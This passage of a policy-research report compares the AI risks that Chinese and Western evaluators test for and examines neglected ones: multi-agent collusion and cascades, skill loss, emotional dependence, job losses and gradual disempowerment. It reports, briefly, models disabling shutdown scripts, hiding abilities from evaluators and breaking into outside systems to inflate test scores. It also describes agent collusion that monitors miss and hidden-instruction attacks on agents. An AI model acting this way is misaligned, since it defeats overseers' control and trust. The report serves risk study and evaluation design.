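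The same people also take part in several projects. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code's safety chapter. He also sits on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The committee also includes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI, CAICT and the EU's AI Office. Because of this overlap, an idea about what to test can spread from Brussels to Shanghai without any government's involvement.

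Governments have been a weaker channel so far. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Unofficial talks have a similar focus. In Hass and Edelman's *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman, who has spent seven years in one such dialogue, discussed cyber and biological risks as concerns that both countries share. But Xi Jinping and Donald Trump's summit in Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

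These talks came too late to explain what evaluators were already testing in 2025. They are more likely to keep the list from changing. A terrorist with a pathogen threatens both governments, so they can easily agree on that risk, and each agreement gives evaluators another reason to concentrate on it. American domestic politics may be having the same effect. In *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* (2026), a column on sharing AI's gains and risks, Wang and Wu complain that a pledge six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September deals mainly with risks such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and leaves out jobs and incomes.

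#### Copying or shared fears?

The two lists may overlap because both sides looked at the same technology and found the same things frightening, not because one group copied from the other. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes roughly this argument. It describes governments from Brasília to Seoul converging on cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and uncontrollable systems, because those outcomes would be catastrophic for all of them.

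Shared fears could explain why the subjects match. But the identical phrases in the company commitments look like copying, and so does Shanghai AI Laboratory's sudden interest in strategic deception after years in which Chinese institutions had paid it little attention.

Chinese evaluators, however, were able to change the list they inherited. They left nuclear and radiological weapons out of their red lines, although both belong to the CBRN category that Western developers had been using since 2023. Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested models for collusion, which was not a standard heading in any Western framework.

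### What the typical threat model leaves out

The risks on the list have a common structure as well as a common history. Most of the threat models behind them follow the same four steps:

1. A single actor sets out to cause harm. This is usually a terrorist group or a criminal. For loss of control it is the model itself.
2. The actor relies on one model.
3. The harm arrives as a sudden event, such as an epidemic or a blackout.
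4. The actor would fail without some scarce ability, which the model supplies and evaluators can measure.

A novice who wants to spread a known virus, for example, needs more than written instructions, because laboratory work goes wrong in ways that only experienced people can diagnose. Evaluators therefore test whether a model can troubleshoot experiments. If it can, it has crossed a threshold. Setting this threshold is the most important step in practice, because it turns a general fear of terrorism into a test that a model can pass or fail. The EU Code builds this step into its rules by calling for measurable tiers based on capability.

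The first two steps exclude multi-agent failures. If a thousand trading agents together cause a crash, there may be no attacker, and each agent could have passed every test individually.

Slow harms are excluded mainly at the third step, because a change such as a generation losing the habit of writing for itself doesn't happen on a single day. They also lack an attacker in the ordinary sense, since a company with a popular product isn't one, even if the product is bad for people.

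Power concentration has an actor and could arrive suddenly, as in a coup, but the model may not contribute a scarce ability. An official who wants to monitor a million citizens needs a lot of cheap, obedient labour, and models far below any dangerous-capability threshold can already read messages and write summaries. The actor may also be the developer or the government, which threat models usually treat as defenders.

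Nuclear weapons, by contrast, fit the template well. A terrorist group with one model and one bomb is a sudden and deliberate threat. A sceptic might object at the fourth step that such a group lacks uranium more than advice, but that is a judgement about this particular risk and has nothing to do with habit. Western frameworks have also named nuclear and radiological weapons from the start, so inheritance cannot explain why evaluators do so little published testing for them.

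A threat model doesn't have to take this shape. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes several harms, such as disinformation and the growing concentration of wealth and power, that make one another worse until together they cause a catastrophe or amount to one. This threat model has no single attacker and no decisive moment. It is also much harder to turn into a test, because an evaluator would need to know how the harms interact before working out what the AI model being tested adds.

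That difficulty suggests that evaluators may have settled on the four-step template because it produces things they can measure. If so, measurement would explain both the gaps and the shared list. But OpenAI put persuasion and autonomy on its list in 2023, when tests for both were crude, and the methods came later. This gives some reason to doubt the explanation, since people seem to have chosen the risks first, at least in those two cases. OpenAI later dropped persuasion, however, so a risk that is hard to test may be easier to remove from a list than to add to one.

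### Longer lists in policy documents

Chinese evaluators have had a much longer list available at home all along. The three classes of risk in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* go far beyond the red lines:

- **Inherent risks** come from the technology's own flaws. The framework lists 17 of them, grouped under models, algorithms, data, and computing infrastructure. They range from made-up answers and biased algorithms to poisoned training data.
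- **Application risks** arise when people misuse AI or deploy it badly. This class includes AI agents, robots and other physical systems, and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
- **Secondary risks** are effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics. The class also includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

The framework's list of risks has grown with each version. A Chinese legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) described version 1.0, from 2024, as focused on inherent and application risks. Version 2.0 added secondary risks such as effects on employment, and version 3.0 focuses more on agents. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, including falling demand for traditional labour and people losing the capacity to learn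 and create independently. The framework is not binding, but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

TC260 took in Western concerns while keeping its own much broader list of risks. Another Chinese expert told China Daily that version 2.0 was "further aligning with international norms". Version 3.0 includes a box on unexpected behaviour, which mentions models disabling shutdown scripts, hiding their abilities from evaluators, and breaking into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last example closely resembles OpenAI's incident of July 2026.

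This means the list of risks in China narrows somewhere between the official guidance and the tests. The guidance included employment and the erosion of skills by September 2025, but Shanghai AI Laboratory's second round of tests, five months later, covered neither. An official of China's internet regulator has acknowledged a similar gap for other risks. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the framework's main points, the official said China urgently needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. If the regulator's own technical priorities lack regular tests, it is not surprising that broad social effects do too.

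A more specific version of the inheritance view is consistent with this. The people who write TC260's frameworks are partly a different group from those who run frontier tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI work closely with foreign evaluators, so their agenda may have come more from colleagues abroad than from their own regulator.

Even so, the Chinese state can get a test built when it wants one. Sheehan and Singer found that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Chinese companies have to check for such content before they offer a chatbot to the public, and that requirement did not come from a Western list of risks. Inheritance may explain what evaluators test by default, but not why nobody with authority over them has changed the default.

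Western policy documents also rarely cover multi-agent failures and power concentration. Researchers at MIT used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents against a taxonomy of AI risks. The documents came from AGORA, a collection kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The five risks covered by the fewest documents were AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, economic and cultural devaluation, power centralisation, and environmental harm. The best-covered subjects included security vulnerabilities, privacy and transparency.

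This supports the inheritance view for multi-agent failures, because an evaluator looking for new subjects in American policy documents would rarely have come across them. The mapping provides almost no evidence about China, however, because most of the documents are American and most of those are federal. The language model also tended to count a subject as covered when a document merely used governance vocabulary, so the ranking is more reliable than any exact count. The best-covered subjects match the frontier list poorly. American policy documents cover privacy and transparency extensively, but neither has become a core subject of frontier testing, which suggests that evaluators take their agenda mainly from one another.

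If both countries inherited the same short list of risks, the people who share it are also best placed to lengthen it, and they have started to. The priorities in the 2026 Singapore Consensus include adversarial testing of several agents working together, and real-world trials of mental-health effects with a gradual rollout, as in clinical trials. Its companion report on agents includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles, but notes that the methods are still immature. Leading evaluators from both countries helped to write or steer the Consensus, which appeared in July. If the short list was the only obstacle, regular tests for these two risks should appear within the next year or two.

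## Failures among interacting AI agents

Most frontier tests examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly give work to groups of AI agents that divide up tasks, check one another's results and deal with other firms' agents. The typical threat model has a single actor relying on a single model, which leaves out such groups. Multi-agent failure is therefore the clearest example supporting the view that evaluators inherited too short a list of risks.

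### How groups of agents fail

The usual taxonomy comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which Lewis Hammond and colleagues wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They distinguish three failure modes, which Casper and Mindermann also cite in the Singapore Consensus:

- **Miscoordination:** agents share a goal but fail to work together. Two agents that manage a hospital's beds might each promise the last free one to a different patient.
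- **Conflict:** agents have different goals and do damage in pursuing them. The purchasing agents of two hospitals might bid against each other for a scarce drug until neither hospital can afford enough of it.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they shouldn't. The pricing agents of rival shops might keep prices high together, although no shopkeeper told them to.

Training models to cooperate would reduce miscoordination and conflict but could make collusion more likely, so no single trait makes a model safe in every group. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines collusion to include tacit collusion, in which agents coordinate without an explicit agreement by watching and imitating one another. A monitor that reads the agents' messages could miss this kind of collusion.

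In a cascading failure, one agent's error becomes another agent's input. For example, a research agent invents a sales figure, a planning agent builds a budget on it, and a purchasing agent places the orders. In a correlated failure, several agents make the same mistake separately because they share a model, training data or a tool. Limits on what agents may pass to one another can stop a cascade, but they don't prevent correlated failures, which can happen without any contact between agents.

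### What single-agent scores leave out

Suppose three AI agents check a company's software, and a fault reaches customers only if all three miss it. In tests, each agent misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of faults. If they all run on one model and always miss the same faults, the group misses 10%, as many as one agent would alone.

Real groups probably fall between fully independent and fully shared errors. Let *b* be the share of faults that no agent can detect, and *q* the probability that an agent independently misses any other fault. Each agent then misses *b* + (1 − *b*)*q* of all faults, while a group of *n* agents misses *b* + (1 − *b*)*q*ⁿ. If each agent misses 10% of faults, and half of those misses come from the shared blind spot, *b* is 5% and *q* is about 5.3%. Three agents together then miss just over 5% of faults, about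 fifty times the rate for independent errors, and a hundred agents would still miss 5%.

A single-agent test gives the same score of 10% in all these cases. An evaluator can tell them apart by giving the agents the same faults and counting how many all of them missed. Because the agents work separately, the evaluator can test each model once and compare the records afterwards. This would cost little more than existing tests, so difficulty of measurement is not a good reason to leave it out.

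Cascades are harder to test because each agent's behaviour depends on what another agent has just told it. The evaluator therefore has to run the whole group. Twenty models can form 1,540 teams of three (counting teams that use a model more than once), and varying the agents' roles or tools adds more combinations.

### The Shanghai collusion experiment

Shanghai AI Laboratory's collusion test of July 2025 is still the most direct study of group behaviour among AI agents that a frontier evaluator has done. The researchers simulated a social media platform with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them AI agents. The ordinary users always ran on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B, and the fraudsters ran on the model being tested. The researchers told the fraudsters to make money by deception but let them decide whether to work together. They measured the share of ordinary users who lost money.

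For 14 of the 18 models, the fraudsters cheated 6% of users or fewer. DeepSeek-R1 was by far the worst, at 41%. To measure the effect of teamwork, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 again without letting the fraudsters share information or coordinate. The share of users cheated fell to 17%, and the share of private conversations that ended in fraud fell from 60% to 35%. This comparison is the most valuable part of the study because testing one fraudster at a time would have missed more than half of the harm.

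The model rankings are less useful because *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines a model's safety score as the share of users who were not defrauded. This score doesn't distinguish models that are unwilling to commit fraud from models that are bad at it. Several Llama and Qwen models scored well mainly because they were bad at it. They started conversations with victims but almost never got money out of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, sometimes refused to take part. The decline in collusion scores among newer models may therefore partly reflect greater skill.

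The length of the test also affected the results, and an evaluator who stopped halfway would have concluded that large networks were much safer. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudsters' model, the researchers compared the usual network with one ten times as large. After 50 rounds, the fraudsters had cheated 13% of users in the usual network and 7.4% in the larger one, but after 100 rounds the figures were 18% and 16.5%.

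A more basic limitation is that the researchers told the fraudster agents to commit fraud. The experiment therefore resembles a case in which one criminal runs ten agents at once, which fits fairly easily into the usual threat model. It is weaker evidence about groups of agents that do harm when nobody wanted them to.

### An agent among other agents

For its second round, in February 2026, the laboratory moved from a simulation to a live platform. It used OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into an agent that can run commands, handle files and browse the web on its owner's computer. Over 48 hours, OpenClaw agents running on four open-weight Chinese models read and posted on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents.

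Each OpenClaw agent can rewrite the file that holds its core instructions. The researchers tested whether agents would change this file after reading other agents' posts, and whether the changes would make them easier to attack. Weaker models mostly left their files alone, while MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote its own extensively. The researchers then gave one of MiniMax's rewritten files to all four models and tried 30 attacks on each, using web pages with hidden instructions.

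The rewritten file seemed to help. Across the four models, attacks succeeded in 35 of 120 cases with the original files and in 24 with the new one. For two of the models, however, the improvement was a single case. The result also depends on what one agent picked up in two days. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* offers a plausible explanation: 38 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook concerned safety or attacks, and the researchers suspected that people had heavily influenced what appeared there. An agent that visited in a different week might have learned something worse.

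The experiment comes close to testing how bad ideas spread, which is the first step of a cascade. But the laboratory compared individual agents before and after exposure. It did not measure whether an agent passed on what it had learned, or what happened to the group.

### Nine benchmarks, mostly about attacks

Academic researchers have done more work on multi-agent risk than the frontier evaluators have. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) reviews 40 safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine of them mainly address multi-agent risk, the most of any of its ten risk categories. Eight of those nine have appeared since the start of 2025.

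Li and colleagues rate coverage of this subject as high, but they find serious limitations when they examine the benchmarks more closely. All nine benchmarks confine the agents to sandboxes (isolated test environments) with a limited set of tools. Six score only safety and ignore whether the agents still did their job, so a group of agents that refused every request would score very well. None tests for failures that cascade from one agent to another, or for coordination problems that develop over a long period in real use.

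Most of the nine are about collusion, leaks of private information, or attacks in which a compromised agent misleads the others. None is mainly about miscoordination, although an ordinary business would probably meet that failure first. The nine also may not all be independent evidence, because MultiAgentFraudBench appears to be a version of the Shanghai collusion test, with the same number of fraud scenarios and the same two headline results.

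Still, some of the benchmarks provide good evidence that groups behave differently from their members:

- **SafeAgents** compared single agents with teams under a central coordinator. On one set of coding tests, the success rate of attacks rose from 62.5% against a single agent to 83.7% against a team.
- **AgentLeak** tracked private information through 1,000 scenarios in areas such as healthcare and finance. Auditors who checked only the final output would have missed 41.7% of the violations, because agents had also revealed information to one another along the way.
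- **MAGPIE** gave agents 200 tasks that required them to share some information and withhold the rest. Without any attacker present, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%.

These models are now more than a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The AgentLeak result is less likely to become outdated, because an evaluator who reads only the agents' final report will miss what the agents told each other, whichever model they use.

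Researchers disagree about how easy collusion is to detect. The statistical audit in ColludeBench, which covers simulated markets, auctions and similar settings, caught every case in 600 runs without a false alarm. In Colosseum, where agents allocated hospital resources or scheduled meetings, a language model monitoring them could not detect collusion reliably, so the researchers had to measure how far the group's result fell short of what honest cooperation would have achieved. That works in a simulation, where the best possible result is known, but in a real market nobody knows exactly what the honest price would have been.

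A developer also can't assume that a model that scores well on other tests will behave well in a group. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four single-agent benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. If scores on one single-agent test don't predict scores on another, they are unlikely to predict how teams of agents behave.

### Western companies

Western developers have also done relevant work, though more of it consists of warnings and controls than tests. In one of several examples that Casper and Mindermann describe, Microsoft attacked a large network of agents and found dangers that arise only at the network level, including "worms" that spread from agent to agent, false information that grows as agents repeat it, and attacks that pass unnoticed through a chain of agents. This is the closest published work to a cascade test, but it was a red-teaming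 exercise, so other evaluators cannot simply rerun it on the next model as they could with a benchmark.

Google DeepMind has described how an attacker could exploit populations of agents. Many agents might rush to use the same resource and overwhelm it, or react to one another faster and faster, as trading programs can in a market crash. They might also synchronise their behaviour without communicating. Evaluators could build tests from these scenarios.

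Anthropic has warned that an agent may trust other agents too readily or let them talk it into something. Its service for running groups of agents limits how far an agent can delegate work, caps the number of agents active at once, and keeps the information given to each sub-agent separate. These limits should contain some cascading failures but would do little about correlated errors, because copies of one model share blind spots however well the service separates them.

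Shared blind spots matter most when agents check one another's work. If the agents that review a business plan or a medical summary run on the same model as the agents that wrote it, the true figure may be closer to the 10% in the earlier example than to the 0.1%.

### Standards in China and Singapore

Chinese regulators moved quickly to address AI agents in 2026, partly because OpenClaw was so popular. The industry ministry warned about OpenClaw's security flaws, and CAICT then started a project to test open-source applications by attacking them. In May, three government bodies released a policy document that Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes as the first in China to treat agents as infrastructure in their own right.

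TC260, the standards committee, has done the most to address interaction between agents. In the spring it published a 90-page report on agent safety that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). One proposed standard would cover the security of multi-agent collaboration, and another would cover the testing and evaluation of agents. The committee prioritized six of the eight for the next year or two, probably starting with a general security framework.

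The report's multi-agent category includes false information that spreads from agent to agent, conflicts that leave agents deadlocked, and overloaded resources. These are failures as Hammond and colleagues use the term, and none requires an attacker. If TC260 turns them into a testing standard, China could have an official method of testing for this risk before any Western country.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which followed in September, is more uneven, despite its appendix on agents. In CCTV News' interview about the new version, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says agents now have their own heading because what they do online increasingly has effects in the physical world. Under that heading, however, TC260 lists four risks that can all arise in a single agent: misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted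 memory.

TC260 does cover group failures in its section on robots and other physical systems. It warns that a fault in one machine, a malicious member or unexpected group behaviour could spread through an automated warehouse, a production line or a swarm of drones. Software agents can fail in the same way, as the committee's own spring report had already recognised. The drafters may have left this off the main list only because of how they divided up the subject, but a company using the list to decide what to test would not find interaction between software agents on it.

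The Singapore government's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI warns that coordination between agents can have unpredictable and cascading effects. It reached version 1.5 in June 2026 and contains 18 risks and 94 controls, according to *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a listing by the software company LatticeFlow AI. The Singapore Consensus gives practical advice under its principle of multi-agent stability. It advises developers to work out how errors could spread, build up, or recur across agents with shared components. It advises companies that use agents to test for behaviour that emerges from their interaction, even if each agent has already passed its own tests. Both groups are also advised to test across systems that share models, tools or infrastructure, which would catch the correlated errors of the three software reviewers. But the Consensus gives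 no test procedure or pass mark for this advice, so two companies could both claim to follow it after doing very different amounts of work.

### Laboratory groups and open deployment

This gap appears to be closing. Researchers have built most of the benchmarks in under two years, large developers have begun to study groups of agents, and standards bodies in several countries now treat interaction as a separate risk. The subject is still at step 2 of the scale, but it is closer to step 3 than the other neglected risks are, because several existing benchmarks could be added to a routine evaluation with little change.

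One possible objection to all this work is that it studies groups of agents unlike those in open deployment. In a laboratory, one team chooses the models, writes the instructions and reads every message. In open deployment, a retailer's agent might negotiate with a supplier's agent while a bank's agent arranges the payment. Each company sees only its own records, and any of them can switch to a new model without telling the others. The worst failures may depend on combinations of agents that no researcher thought to test.

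The benchmark review partly supports this objection. Li and colleagues found that tests in more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than simpler tests of similar risks. Their finding is about agent safety in general, but it suggests that the nine multi-agent benchmarks understate the problem, because they all run in sandboxes.

The objection is weaker for teams of agents that belong to one company. A business that runs twenty copies of one model on its own computers can choose the agents and read their messages, much as a laboratory can. Companies already use such teams, and tests like SafeAgents and AgentLeak apply directly to them. Frontier evaluators could start with these teams without waiting for a method that covers the whole economy.

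Tests of how different companies' agents interact are hard to make both realistic and repeatable. Moltbook was a real platform full of other people's agents, but its content changed from day to day, so two models tested a month apart would have faced different conditions. A simulated market stays the same for every model but leaves out much of what makes real markets unpredictable. Evaluators will probably need to run a fixed simulation before each release and monitor live platforms afterwards.

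They will also need to settle who is responsible. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers this kind of interaction between organisations and maps who can act on each of the risks it selects. Casper and Mindermann likewise conclude that no party can put the necessary safeguards in place alone. A developer that catches its own model colluding in a simulation can delay the release. But if the problem appears only when its model interacts with a competitor's, each developer can truthfully report that its own model passed, and no existing threshold applies to the pair.

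## Slow harms to society, and the view that they cannot be tested before release

Frontier evaluators usually have a few days or weeks with a model before its release. In that time they can find out whether the model can explain how to grow a virus, because the evidence is in what it writes, but not whether people who talk to it every evening will have fewer friends in three years.

On the measurement view, this difference explains why evaluators don't test for slow societal harms. These harms include lost jobs, lost skills, emotional dependence on chatbots and a gradual loss of human influence over institutions. All of them develop after the test, once millions of people have used the model long enough to change their habits. Employers, schools and governments then adapt, which can reduce the harm or make it worse. For example, a school that brings back handwritten exams changes how a chatbot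 affects its pupils' writing. To show that the model caused a change, researchers also need to compare its users with people, or a whole country, that did without it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control. No single agent or event causes it, so managing it depends in large part on how a society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Pre-release tests happen too early to reveal much about that.

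### How many people a trial would need

Time is only part of the problem, because small effects also take very large samples. Suppose that 5% of young adults develop an anxiety disorder in a given year, and a researcher wants to know whether using a chatbot raises the figure to 6%. The researcher assigns people at random either to use the chatbot or to go without. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

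n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

*p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16.

With *p* at 5.5% and *d* at one percentage point, the researcher needs about 8,300 people per group. Halving *d* roughly quadruples that number, because the formula divides by *d* squared. The table adds two cases closer to what a developer would face.

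| What the researcher wants to detect | Rates compared | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| A rise of one percentage point | 5% and 6% | 8,300 |
| A rise of half a point | 5% and 5.5% | 31,800 |
| A rise of one point, when 40% of the comparison group uses a similar chatbot anyway | 5.4% and 6% | 23,900 |
| A new model that is slightly worse than the old one | 5.9% and 6% | 895,000 |

The third case is hard to avoid now that chatbots are so widely used. The fourth matters most for a release decision, because a developer with a chatbot already on the market needs to know whether the next model will make things worse. No company will run a trial with 1.8 million people before each launch. Yet an effect of a tenth of a percentage point would matter, because it would amount to at least 700,000 people among the 700 million or more who, according to Bengio and colleagues, were using leading AI systems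 every week in early 2026.

These numbers apply to fairly rare outcomes that a person either has or doesn't. A questionnaire that scores everyone's loneliness yields much more information per participant. The formula for such a scale is 16/δ², where δ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, so detecting a difference of 0.2 takes only 400 people per group. Some studies would therefore need too many people, but others are feasible, especially where a chatbot affects most of its users slightly.

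### Pupils and chatbot users

Researchers have already measured skill loss in a trial of manageable size. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high school pupils access to AI tutors for mathematics and then took it away, as described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, and consisted of four 90-minute sessions.

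Some pupils used "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used "GPT Tutor", which had added instructions to protect learning, and a third group had no AI. During practice, grades rose by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. Once access ended, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the group that had no AI, while the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a crutch.

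This trial is good evidence against the claim that slow harms are unmeasurable in principle. The harm appeared within one school term, on an ordinary exam, with a clean comparison group. But the trial measured how well pupils learned a few topics, which is a narrower outcome than a generation losing a skill. It also couldn't show whether pupils or teachers would have adapted after a year.

Another difficulty is that both tutors ran on GPT-4, yet one harmed learning and the other mostly did not. An evaluator who tested only the bare model would have given both the same verdict, so the product is the right thing to test here. A company that sells its own chatbot can do this without much difficulty.

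Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI also ran a controlled study of emotional dependence, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (March 2025). They followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Voice seemed to have some advantages over text at first, but these shrank among heavy users.

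The result about heavy use is weaker than it sounds, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study compares versions of the product and cannot show how chatbots affect people in general.

The study's size also limits the effects it could detect. Each of the three interfaces had about 327 users, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations on a questionnaire. Comparing two groups of 490 would reliably reveal an increase in a disorder that affects 5% of people only if the rate nearly doubled. The study is reasonable evidence about shifts in average mood over a month, but it provides little evidence about rare breakdowns or the effects of years of use.

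### Young workers in South Korea and Europe

Employment is much harder to study, because researchers cannot assign a control group to a labour market without AI. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, instead compared jobs in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, with jobs in June 2026. The Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) reports that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs at the end of the period. Sectors highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of those, or 94%. Youth employment fell by 31.4% in IT services and by 16.6% in computer programming. Meanwhile, people in their 50s gained 230,000 jobs, 173,000 of them in exposed sectors.

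This is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI were taking over junior work. Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) strengthens the case by reporting that youth employment fell more in industries where AI automates tasks than in those where it mainly assists workers.

However, the bank's own researchers declined to attribute the whole decline to AI. South Korea's population is shrinking, some firms may be correcting for excessive hiring after the pandemic, and many already preferred experienced staff. *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* (Jun, 2026) reports that in October the bank also attributed worsening job quality for young people to semiconductor-driven growth, which creates few regular jobs, and to inflexible labour market institutions.

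The unemployment figures also don't show a simple effect of AI. The average rate among young graduates fell from 8.2% in 2019–2022 to 7% afterwards. It fell further among young people with less education, from 8% to 5.4%. The bank's argument is based on the gap that opened between the two groups. The 94% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many young people worked in exposed sectors to begin with.

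In *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026) of the European Central Bank tried to remove the effect of the business cycle, one rival explanation. They estimated how employment normally follows economic growth and then examined the changes that growth did not explain. Slow growth broadly explained the level of youth employment in the euro area as a whole. But in information and communication technology, young people's employment fell by 18.6% between early 2023 and early 2026, more than the sector's own growth could explain.

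Chaloupka and Dias da Silva still concluded that they could not attribute the pattern to generative AI on the evidence they had. They cite three US studies that are consistent with AI harming young workers' prospects, and a fourth that attributes the harm to remote work.

Better data may settle some of this within a few years, but even a perfect answer would be of limited use for a release decision, because it would give the combined effect of every AI model in use, and a firm that has stopped hiring graduates may well use several. An evaluator could measure which entry-level tasks a new model completes without help, and the Korean comparison between automating and assisting industries suggests that this would have some predictive value. But forecasting job losses from that measurement would require guessing what thousands of employers will do, so the measurement view is largely right about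 employment.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe the slow harm with the highest stakes. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
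2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need their labour and thought to function.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that favour more replacement.
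6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually struggle even to meet basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the claim in step 2 that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues support this claim with the example of states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and this check on rulers would weaken if AI ran the security forces.

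Some obvious remedies could backfire. If the government replaced lost wages with a payment to every citizen, people would come to depend on the state for their income at the same time as it stopped needing their taxes.

This could happen even if every individual AI system does what its users ask, so a model could pass every test for deception and sabotage and still contribute to the drift. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring whole societies by tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of popular content that people still create, and the complexity of legislation. They concede that many societal systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. They also propose measuring how well a model can sway people's emotions, write persuasively or create new ideologies, which, unlike these societal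 measures, could be done before release. Existing manipulation tests cover some of this.

#### Would everyone lose?

The main objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the most convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with a small group in charge of everyone else, rather than with all humans losing power. If wages disappeared, people would still own companies and could have AI invest for them. Political leaders and company heads with truthful AI advisers would see their own loss of power coming, and would be few enough to agree on a response. The essay's guess is that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

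Kulveit's reply, *Also very rough response*, disputes the idea that ownership or office guarantees control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over it. An AI system that works for a government might likewise serve the institution and not the person nominally in charge. Another participant answered that British kings gave up their powers after rebellions and a beheading, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual, peaceful change.

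The objection is fairly persuasive about the most powerful people, who would have the means and motive to protect themselves, but it is much less reassuring for everyone else. If it is right, gradual disempowerment would slowly concentrate power, and testing a single model still wouldn't reveal it.

The same essay argues that gradual problems leave time to respond, and that by then people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a sociological reason to expect a response: societies rarely move towards disaster without anyone objecting. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the harm worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance and political conflict.

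But people have to notice a slow harm before they can resist it, so how much time they have to respond depends on whether anyone is measuring the harm. In one scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, GDP grows rapidly and public services improve while people's influence declines, so the usual statistics would be reassuring for years.

### Monitor the slow harms, test for the irreversible ones

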